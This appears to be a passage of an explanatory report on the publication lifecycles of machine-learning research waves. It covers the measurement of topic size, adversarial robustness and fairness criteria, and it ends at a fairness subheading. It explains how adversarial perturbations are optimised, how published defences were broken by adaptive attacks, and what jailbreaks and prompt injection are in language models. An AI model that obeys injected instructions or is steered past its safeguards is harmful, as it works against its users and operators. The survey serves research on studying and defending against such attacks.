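# Publication lifecycles of machine-learning research waves and what they predict for preference alignment

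## How the size of a research topic is measured

A research wave is a rapid rise in the number of papers on one topic, and any plateau or decline that follows. Four such waves in machine learning concern how models behave once people rely on them. Adversarial robustness research studies inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, and defences against them. Fairness research measures how unequally models treat people or groups and looks for ways to reduce the disparity. Explainability research tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs, often after the fact. Preference alignment, which has surged since 2022, trains a model on judgements of which of several outputs is better. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the model learns to score well against a reward fitted to human comparisons.

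Analysts track a research wave with a publication curve, which plots the number or percentage of papers on a topic at chosen venues each year. The curve does not measure how good the work was or whether anyone used it. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly in the proceedings of annual conferences, so conferences supply most of the data. The three large general conferences are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

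### Count and share

A topic's count is the number of papers on it in a year, at stated venues or in a stated database. Its share is that count divided by the total number of papers at the same venues or in the same database that year. A peak is the year in which one of these measures is highest, and a plateau is a period in which it stays roughly level. Both terms are unclear unless the writer names the measure, because count and share can peak years apart.

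If a topic's paper count grows by a fraction g in a year and the venue's total grows by v, the topic's share of the venue's papers is multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + v). The share therefore falls whenever g is smaller than v, even if g is large. At a growing venue, the share cannot peak later than the count, because after the count peaks the topic has fewer papers in a larger total. A topic whose share is falling may still be years away from its highest count.

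Machine-learning venues grow so fast that a topic's paper count can rise while its share of all papers falls. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted accepted main-track papers (a conference's principal research papers, without workshops) at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, the computational linguistics conference ACL and the computer vision conference CVPR. The total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, or about 30% a year. At that rate, a topic with constant output loses nearly a quarter of its share each year, and a topic has to double its output in under three years to keep its share.

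Growth has since sped up. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 main-track papers for NeurIPS in 2026, 6,352 for ICML and 5,355 for ICLR. The total of 19,603 is 58% higher than the 12,391 that Khanbayov and Kurban list for the same three conferences in 2025. A topic whose paper count rose by 50% at these venues in 2026 therefore made up a smaller share of all papers than the year before.

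Fairness is an example of a topic whose paper count rose in 2025 while its share of all papers probably fell. The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), tracks papers at six conferences: ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, the general AI conference AAAI, and two smaller meetings on the social side of AI, AIES and FAccT. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 462 papers on fairness and bias in 2025, up 13% on 2024. Over the same year, the number of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together rose by about 38%. If all six conferences had grown at that rate, the share of fairness papers would have fallen by about 18%, since 1.13 / 1.38 is about 0.82. The 18% is only an illustration, because the growth rate covers just three of the six conferences. That the share fell is more certain than the size of the fall, because the share could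 have held steady only if AAAI, AIES and FAccT had together shrunk that year.

### Which papers belong to a topic

To measure the size of a research topic, researchers must first decide which papers belong to it. Precision and recall describe how well a method does this. Precision is the fraction of the papers it selects that belong to the topic, and recall is the fraction of the topic's papers that it finds.

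A keyword search over titles and abstracts takes the least work to set up. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested one at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Their list of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms took two years to curate by hand. The search found 50% of 88,305 papers from top AI conferences, all of which it should have identified as AI research. Keyword searches can miss papers because vocabulary changes within a decade and technical abstracts often contain only obscure terms.

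Broader search terms find more papers but also more irrelevant ones. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an online history of the field with counts from the preprint repository arXiv, dropped "interpretability" as a standalone search term because it matched almost all of general machine learning. Small differences in wording can nearly triple a topic's measured size, even within one dataset. Khanbayov and Kurban find 3,720 papers in 2025 with a keyword that contains the phrase "language model", but only about 1,296 under their standardised label "large language models".

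Citation clustering does not depend on the words in a paper. An algorithm groups papers that cite one another, and the analyst labels each group as a whole. Schoeberl and colleagues treated a cluster as AI research if most of its classifiable papers were, and this recovered 76% of the conference papers. The typical errors come from labelling by majority, which includes off-topic papers in on-topic clusters and misses on-topic papers in other clusters. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that citation clusters do not correspond neatly to topics. The clusters in the CSET test also needed at least 50 publications, so a very young topic could not have had its own cluster.

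A trained classifier learns from papers that people have already labelled, so it reproduces their judgements about where a topic begins and ends, including any disagreements between them. The classifier in the CSET comparison learned from the subject tags that authors and volunteer editors attach to arXiv preprints. It reached 81% recall on the conference papers, the best of the methods tested, though many of those papers were also in its training data. The papers it failed to recognise as AI research included one on differentially private data release and one on selection bias in causal inference, both close to topics that appear in counts of responsible AI.

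Language models can classify papers by topic with few hand-labelled examples. Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each title and abstract in one sentence, then decide from the summary whether the paper concerned the development of large language models, chip design and fabrication, or neither. On their labelled sample, precision was 88% and recall 100% for language models, and 86% and 73% for chips. Because the method uses only titles and abstracts, a change in how researchers present their work can look like a change in what they work on. The wording of the prompt also affects which papers count as part of the topic, as the choice of terms in a keyword list would.

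The results of these methods differ more than their scores suggest. Schoeberl and colleagues searched 72 million publications for AI research using four methods: keywords, clusters, the classifier and an automatic field-of-study score. About five million publications were marked as AI research by at least one method, and roughly 595,000 by all four.

A search that misses half of a topic's papers every year still gives the right growth rate, but one that misses a larger share each year understates it. For example, a keyword list based on the vocabulary of 2019 can make a topic appear to level off while it is still growing, because newer papers use different terms.

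### Three series for neighbouring topics

Three current series on overlapping topics show the consequences: responsible AI in the AI Index, AI safety in a 2026 classification of conference papers, and AI safety in the database of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project.

According to Stanford HAI's methodological appendix, the AI Index team scraped conference websites and paper repositories for keywords in four groups: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. People then checked the papers found through the most ambiguous terms, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest. These checks can remove irrelevant papers but cannot recover relevant ones that the keywords missed. The published list includes "safety", "red teaming" and "adversarial attack", but has no entry for alignment, human feedback, preferences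 or reward models. A paper on RLHF is counted only if it happens to use one of the listed terms, so the AI Index is a poor measure of the preference-alignment wave.

The report also gives two totals for each year. The first counts each paper once and rises from 329 in 2019 to 696 in 2022 and 1,521 in 2025. The second counts a paper once for every subtopic it touches and rises from 777 in 2022 to 1,756 in 2025. Both grew by a factor of about 2.2 between 2022 and 2025. They are easy to confuse because both appear as totals on neighbouring charts, and comparing 777 with 1,521 would understate the growth as a little under 2.

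The conference classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers. Its yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, and its share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 count is too low because it excludes NeurIPS, but the share is comparable with earlier years.

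ETO works on a different scale, running its classifier over the English-language AI articles in a corpus of more than 280 million scholarly works. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall.

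| Series | What counts as on-topic | Where | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Fairness, privacy, transparency, security and safety | Six conferences | 696 (2022); 1,521 (2025) | Near 8% at the four general conferences (2025) |
| Conference classification | Safety of frontier systems, misalignment | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 48 (2022); 744 (2025) | 1.0% (2022); 6.1% (2025) |
| ETO | Safety broadly, with robustness, explainability and bias | English-language articles in a general corpus | About 45,000 (2018–2023) | About 2% of AI research |

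Between 2022 and 2025, the AI Index series roughly doubled while the number of safety papers in the conference classification grew more than fifteen-fold, although both cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. The AI Index counts fairness and much of explainability as responsible AI, while the conference classification puts them in separate classes. Even the AI Index's narrower category of security and safety had 162 papers in 2019, when the classification had 9 safety papers. The AI Index category covers attacks and vulnerabilities of any sort, whereas the classification seems to include such work only if the abstract ties it to the risks of advanced systems, which few abstracts did in 2019. Some of the steep rise in the classification may therefore come from researchers adopting the language of AI safety for work they would have done anyway.

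ETO's *How we define AI safety* sets out a deliberately broad definition that includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions and the monitoring of deployed systems, but leaves out most research on privacy. Even people find this definition hard to apply. According to ETO's *Documentation*, when CSET researchers labelled 256 articles a second time, they agreed with the first labels in 75% of cases. The classifier has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so about a quarter of the articles it selects are not safety research, and it misses about a fifth of those that are. These errors largely offset each other in a total count. But the labelled articles came from a pool already rich in safety work, and precision is probably lower in the full corpus, where safety papers are rare. Some of the rules that generated the classifier's training labels also rely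 on publication year, which is a drawback when measuring change over time.

Figures from different ETO releases are not directly comparable. In the older release, 30% of safety articles had American authors, compared with 21% in the newer one, which covers a window only one year later. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which is a more likely cause of the difference than a sudden drop in the American share.

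### Has the responsible-AI share been flat?

Stanford HAI states that responsible AI makes up about 8% of papers at the general conferences and that this proportion "has remained flat since 2019". In 2025 the share was 7.6% at ICLR, 7.7% at ICML and 8.0% at both NeurIPS and AAAI. But Stanford HAI reports in the same sentence that AAAI's share fell from around 13% in 2024, so the proportion was not flat at that conference.

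The AI Index doesn't give yearly totals for the venues, but Khanbayov and Kurban's counts for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS allow a rough test. The last column of the table shows the AI Index count divided by those totals, scaled so that 2019 equals 100.

| Year | Responsible-AI papers, six venues | All papers, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Ratio (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 2,697 | 100 |
| 2020 | 489 | 3,665 | 109 |
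| 2021 | 644 | 4,371 | 121 |
| 2022 | 696 | 5,012 | 114 |
| 2023 | 992 | 6,656 | 122 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 8,933 | 117 |
| 2025 | 1,521 | 12,391 | 101 |

The statement holds up well over the whole period, since both columns grew about 4.6-fold and the ratio ended about where it started. But the ratio varied along the way. It rose by about a fifth by 2021, stayed above its starting level through 2024, and fell by 14% in 2025. The count of responsible-AI papers grew throughout, including by 19% in 2025, so the changes in the ratio are not visible from the counts alone.

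A weakness of the test is that its numerator includes three venues missing from its denominator. Applying the 2025 percentages to the size of each conference gives about 960 responsible-AI papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so more than a third of the 1,521 came from AAAI, AIES and FAccT. Those three venues may account for some or all of the hump in the middle years. The published counts are consistent with a flat share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS but are too coarse to prove it.

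### Lag, rejection and work published elsewhere

Publication counts lag behind the research they measure. For NeurIPS 2026, MyHuiban's *Conference Information* lists a submission deadline of 4 May, decisions on 24 September and a conference date of 6 December. Papers in the 2026 proceedings therefore report work that was ready seven months before the conference, and a change in researchers' interests that summer will not appear in the proceedings until 2027. Published proceedings are complete from the start, but large databases have to wait for their sources to deliver new records, and ETO warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. A dip in the last two years of a database's counts is therefore not evidence of decline.

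Accepted papers are also a small part of what researchers write. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions measure researchers' effort better than acceptances, which also depend on reviewers' decisions. The overall acceptance rate has stayed roughly steady, so the two totals have grown together. Within a single topic, they may grow at different rates, because papers may become easier or harder to get accepted as reviewers' tastes change.

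The AI Index refers to accepted papers in its chapter but to submissions in its appendix. The series must count acceptances, because eight per cent of NeurIPS submissions in 2025 would be about 1,720 papers, more than the total of 1,521 for all six venues.

Much work never enters a main track. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for its 2026 meeting, and main-track counts exclude their papers. Journals accept papers all year, but the journal track that NeurIPS (2026) announced for the same meeting includes only 88 of them. Preprint counts can also show a different trend. For RLHF, *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 arXiv papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Other safety research appears in company reports and blog posts. The conference classification includes only nine papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators.

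Collections built from citations can include papers from outside the conferences, but they have a different bias. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* began with about 350 known papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety. This method misses any line of work that does not cite the starting set and most writing that never appeared on arXiv.

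## Adversarial robustness from 2013 to 2026

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn the answer "cat" into "dog". Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the classifier and L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the change δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

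maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, measured as either the largest change to any one pixel value (ℓ∞) or the straight-line distance between the two images (ℓ2). A common limit is 8/255 under ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. To find a good δ, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker then takes a small step in that direction, trims the change back to the limit and repeats.

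Adversarial training, the best-known defence, builds this attack into the training of the model. The defender chooses the model's weights θ so that the worst-case loss is small on average over the training data:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

This is a min-max problem, with the attacker's maximisation inside the defender's minimisation. In practice, the defender approximately solves the inner problem for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images. Each update requires an attack first, so training takes much more computation.

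### The publication curve

Researchers were already writing about how to get past learned spam filters in 2004, before the rise of deep learning. The modern wave began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny perturbations could fool deep image classifiers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted 1,162 papers cited in 16 review articles into attacks and defences. Both kinds were rare until about 2015, and attack papers outnumbered defence papers from 2016. The numbers drop after 2022, which Zhang attributes to citation lag, since reviews take so long to write and publish that they miss most recent work.

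The longest-running record is a list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples kept by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic. Carlini (2018) put the total at more than 1,000 on a page last updated in November 2019. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries. Between those dates, it grew by an average of at most 2,200 papers a year. The two totals don't show how many papers appeared in each year, so they can't be used to date a peak or a plateau.

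Waseda University has continued the list automatically and found 2,806 more papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 2,900 a year. That is a third above the earlier average. But if output was climbing between 2019 and 2025, it may already have reached 2,900 a year by the time Carlini stopped. Output since then could therefore have grown, levelled off, or even fallen modestly from a recent peak.

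The two lists may also include different kinds of papers. The Waseda researchers trained a classifier on word frequencies in Carlini's entries and list every new paper it scores at 40% or more. In tests on papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen listed paper above an unlisted one 99.8% of the time. Even with ranking this accurate, the list could include many unrelated papers, because relevant papers are rare and the cut-off determines how many papers are accepted. If the classifier wrongly accepted 0.5% of 60,000 unrelated papers in a year, the list would gain 300 entries.

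The entries for August 2026 suggest that some of this is happening. They include a paper on web firewalls that detect SQL injection, a common attack on databases, and another on using quantum machine learning to detect attacks on power systems. Neither appears to be about adversarial examples, though both use the terms "attack" and "detection". The list also includes papers on data poisoning and hidden backdoors, and many on language models.

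Research on adversarial machine learning has shifted between countries, according to ETO, which tracks English-language articles by the country of their authors' organisations.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Change in annual output | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | +105% | 25.9 |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 |
| India | 3,848 | +395% | 11.7 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | +23% | 35.0 |
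| Germany | 905 | −13% | 30.6 |

Research on adversarial robustness was still growing worldwide, but an American researcher could reasonably have felt that it was fading, since American output on the topic fell while machine learning as a whole grew fast. If each country's output had changed by the same amount each year, China would have gone from about 980 articles in 2019 to 2,010 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,060 to 960. China's gain would then be more than ten times the American loss. American articles have more citations on average, but part of that gap may come from age, because countries whose output grew quickly have newer articles on average, which have had less time to collect citations.

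Stanford HAI's AI Index has yearly counts for security and safety, a category wider than robustness. The last column below gives these counts divided by the number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and has the same mismatch of venues as the earlier test of the responsible-AI share.

| Year | Security-and-safety papers, six venues | Ratio to all papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (2019 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
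| 2019 | 162 | 100 |
| 2020 | 168 | 76 |
| 2021 | 215 | 82 |
| 2022 | 285 | 95 |
| 2023 | 276 | 69 |
| 2024 | 521 | 97 |
| 2025 | 641 | 86 |

In 2023 the count dipped slightly while the conferences grew by a third, so the ratio fell sharply. The count nearly doubled in 2024, although the data through 2023 could have suggested that the wave was over. The timing suggests that safety work on language models caused much of the rebound, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and conference papers take time to follow. The AI Index does not separate that work from research on image perturbations, so the rise from 276 to 641 is not evidence that the older topic revived.

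*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) searched the titles of the 1,918 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020, checked the matches by hand, and kept 91, or 4.7% of the conference, about attacks that interfere with how a model works or defences against them. The same share of all papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025 would be nearly 590. The AI Index found only 641 papers that year, in a much wider category and at twice as many conferences. Keyword searches miss papers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that robustness in the narrow sense has lost share since 2020.

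None of these worldwide series shows fewer papers now than in 2019. Each has either kept rising or levelled off, though the share of papers at the main conferences has probably fallen. The clearest change is in what researchers attack and defend, so "change of object" describes the record better than "decline" does. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use data in tables, found that publications rose from 2018 to 2021 and then began to level off. Meanwhile, research on automated red teaming, which uses software to look for inputs that make a system misbehave, grew rapidly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counted 376 publications on it in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. The fall in 2025 may only reflect slow indexing.

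### Defences under re-evaluation

Researchers can easily overestimate a defence. They want to show that no small change to an input will fool the model, but an experiment can only show that the attacks they tried failed. If those attacks were weak, a fragile model looks robust. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a fairer test.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner re-tested defences that had appeared at ICLR that year. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) covers 13 of them and lists seven as broken. The other six either held up or were outside the scope of the exercise. According to *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020), most of the defences had only made the loss so hard to optimise that standard attacks, which follow the gradient, could no longer find the adversarial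 examples, but slightly modified attacks still could.

Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they took from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Testing had improved since 2018, and all but three of the papers included a real attempt at an adaptive attack. But these attempts were too weak, and the defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018. Carlini was most worried that the researchers who proposed them knew about this kind of failure and argued at length that it did not explain their results.

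Carlini argues that the field had grown too large to review well. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between fifty and a hundred defence papers, too many for the few reviewers who could judge them, so some flawed papers got in by luck. He also argues that authors had little reason to attack their own work hard, because a successful attack would leave them with an unpublishable negative result, and that reviewers tended to reject papers that claimed protection only under narrow conditions, which favoured sweeping claims that were usually wrong. The pressure on reviewers has hardly eased since then. ICLR received 11,663 submissions in 2025, up from 489 in 2017, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

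Zhang sees a similar imbalance across AI security. An attack paper needs one success against one system, while a defence has to work across models, datasets and attackers without making the system less useful. In Zhang's sample, attack papers outnumber defence papers by 1.24 to 1, but the ratio varies widely by venue, from 2.1 to 1 at security venues and 4.6 to 1 at the computer vision conference CVPR to a majority of defences at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found the same split in more than 400 papers from six leading venues. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues were about defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from the general machine-learning conferences.

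By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences, a small part of the literature. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched ten years of arXiv papers and found 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. Carlini and his co-authors chose to re-test defences that looked interesting, so the failure rate they found may not apply to the rest. But outsiders have probably never tried hard to break most of the others, so the published scores are weak evidence that those defences work.

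### Robustness scores in 2026

Standard benchmarks have made robustness scores more trustworthy. Researchers now usually test models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of automated attacks, and report robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is the same percentage on unaltered images.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robust models have a clean accuracy of 82–94% but a robust accuracy of 27–64% at the usual limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy is 16–54% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 26–64% on the larger photographs of ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255. These ranges describe the models in the comparison and are not records. On CIFAR-10, the robust models are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than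 ordinary models with the same architecture.

Models score higher when the attacker is limited to smaller changes to the image, so a robustness score means little without the norm and the limit. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one model in the comparison has a clean accuracy of 95.5% and a robust accuracy of 87.3%.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robustness improves with model size, data and computation. It estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the methods of the time would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. People in the study classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. Most of their errors were on images that the attack had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted.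 A perfect score is therefore the wrong target on this benchmark, although the models in *VanillaBench* are still far below 90%.

### Did small perturbations matter?

The size limit became standard partly because it was convenient. Carlini recalls that early papers often left "close" undefined or used unusual distance measures. An attack he co-developed worked under all the common measures, which helped make them standard.

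In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to respect such a limit. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* quotes them as being "unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". An attacker may prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer, but usually has other options. In the review's example, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras would find it far easier to put mud on the number plate, or a spray that causes glare, than to use a carefully computed perturbation.

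Many practitioners were not convinced of the threat either. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but had no tools to study or counter them. One respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". *Ares* attributes this scepticism in part to the usual threat model and to a shortage of tools for simulating more realistic contests between attackers and defenders.

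Defenders of the research replied that it also had a scientific purpose. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which Carlini co-wrote as a guide to testing defences, lists security as only one reason to study them. Another is that robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy does not. A classifier can beat people on ordinary images yet do no better than random guessing after a perturbation that would not mislead a person, which suggests that it makes decisions very differently. Limiting the size of perturbations also lets researchers compare methods on equal terms. A model must pass this small-perturbation test to be robust against attackers with more freedom, since they can still make small changes, but passing it is not sufficient.

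This reply defends the test convincingly, but Gilmer and colleagues' objection still applies to papers that presented better scores as protection against real attackers. The security argument has become stronger, though. Carlini wrote in 2024 that adversarial examples had once been only an academic concern because hardly anyone used machine-learning models in practice. Now that large companies depend on these models, attackers have more to gain.

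Both sides mostly assumed that models should resist attack. *Adversarial for Good?* questions this assumption because people may have good reasons to defeat a system, such as avoiding facial recognition. It examined the broader-impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Of the 88 adversarial papers that included one, 62 treated robustness as good regardless of what the system was for, and only 11 did not. In 38 papers, the authors described attackers as bad and defenders as good, and eight rejected that view. Military funders had supported 32 of the 91 papers, though *Adversarial for Good?* does not claim that the funding determined the authors' views. Authors may also have written what they expected reviewers to accept, since 58 of the 88 statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work.

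### The move to language models

After 2022, much of the field turned to large language models. Researchers began to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has tried to block, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of a model that reads it. They also studied older topics, such as data poisoning, in the new systems.

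Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025; ICML proceedings, 2026) that this has made progress harder to achieve and to recognise. They say the field has moved from a problem it could state precisely but not solve to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, with no formal definition |
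| What the attacker may change | Pixel values, within a limit | Any part of the text, and sometimes the model's weights |
| How to look for the worst case | Follow the gradient | Search a vast space of possible texts, where skilled people often do better than software |
| How to score a defence | Accuracy on a fixed test set | Judgements of harm, often by another model, and checks that the defended model is still useful |
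| Whether others can repeat the test | Usually, on a known model | Often not, because companies change closed models without notice |

A size limit on changes to an image stops the attacker from simply replacing a cat with a dog, but jailbreak prompts have no natural limit, because the developer wants the model never to give certain answers, whatever the prompt. Jailbreaks also lack the formal basis for adversarial training, whose inner maximisation needs a defined set of changes and a loss that measures harm. Developers instead train on known attacks, add filters or use other partial measures, none of which comes with a guarantee. Some early evaluations of such defences have proved too optimistic.

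Scores are less reliable as well. Rando and colleagues point out that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would look completely safe, so researchers also have to measure usefulness, which is harder for a general assistant than for a classifier with one task.

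Unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model, is an example of a precise problem that became vague. The original aim was to produce a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given data point, and exact solutions exist. For language models, researchers want to remove whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. The boundary between the two is unclear, and a model that no longer states a fact may still store it in its weights.

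There are several replies, some of which Rando and colleagues discuss. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, as critics of research on small perturbations had asked. Another is that blocking certain outputs should be easier than classifying every image correctly, though it may not be, because a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the most determined attackers.

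Results from 2025 fit that distinction. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" for ordinary use on the AILuminate safety benchmark, but every model tested did worse against jailbreak attempts. So good behaviour in ordinary use does not carry over fully to deliberate attack. These results don't show whether worst-case robustness is improving. Measuring that would require testing successive models with strong attacks under the same conditions.

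Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A demonstration can be valuable for the first purpose even if nobody can define "harm" exactly. For the second, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the earlier one of small perturbations. Although a decade of work on that problem brought better measurement but no solution, they still favor narrow problems because researchers who cannot solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving the broader one.

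## Fairness in machine learning

Unlike researchers on adversarial robustness, who agreed on one precise problem but could not solve it, fairness researchers defined many precise goals and then proved that a model usually cannot meet several of them at once. Most of their early work was about systems that score people, such as tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will repay a loan. Much of the newer work is about how language models describe and treat social groups.

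### Three criteria and why they conflict

Suppose a tool gives each defendant a risk score S between 0 and 1 and labels everyone above a threshold high risk. Write Ŷ = 1 for a high-risk label, Y = 1 for a person who goes on to reoffend, and G for the person's group. Three common criteria are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G) is the same for every group. The tool labels the same proportion of each group high risk.
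- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, G) is the same for every group, both for Y = 1 and for Y = 0. Future reoffenders have the same chance of a high-risk label in every group (the true positive rate), and so do people who will not reoffend (the false positive rate).
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s for every score and every group. Among people with a score of 0.6, 60% reoffend, whichever group they belong to.

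The criteria conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different proportions of people who reoffend. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The table compares three imaginary tools, each meeting one criterion.

| Tool | Group | High-risk labels | Reoffend among high risk | Reoffend among low risk | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
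| Calibrated | A | 80 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 96% | 64% |
| Calibrated | B | 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 60% | 10% |
| Equalized odds | A | 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | B | 32 | 16 of 32 (50%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 80% | 20% |
| Demographic parity | A | 35 | 35 of 35 (100%) | 15 of 65 (23%) | 70% | 0% |
| Demographic parity | B | 35 | 20 of 35 (57%) | 0 of 65 (0%) | 100% | 19% |

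The calibrated tool gives everyone a score of 0.6 or 0.1, and each score means the same chance of reoffending in both groups. But 64% of the people in group A who would not have reoffended get a high-risk label, compared with 10% in group B. The equalized-odds tool has the same error rates in both groups, but its high-risk label means an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The demographic-parity tool labels 35 people in each group as high-risk. Even with the best possible predictions under that constraint, it misses 15 future reoffenders in group A and wrongly labels 15 people in group B.

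A short calculation shows that better engineering would not help. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the proportion of its high-risk people who reoffend. In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels TPR × p × N future reoffenders, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each of them it wrongly labels (1 − PPV) / PPV others. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − p) × N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

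FPR = TPR × (1 − PPV) / PPV × p / (1 − p)

For the calibrated tool, this gives a false positive rate of 0.96 × 0.667 × 1 = 0.64 in group A and 0.60 × 0.667 × 0.25 = 0.10 in group B. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless PPV is 1, which means the tool produces no false positives. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2016. The same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores. Future reoffenders can have the same average score in every group, and so can everyone else, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

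### From early definitions to a conference

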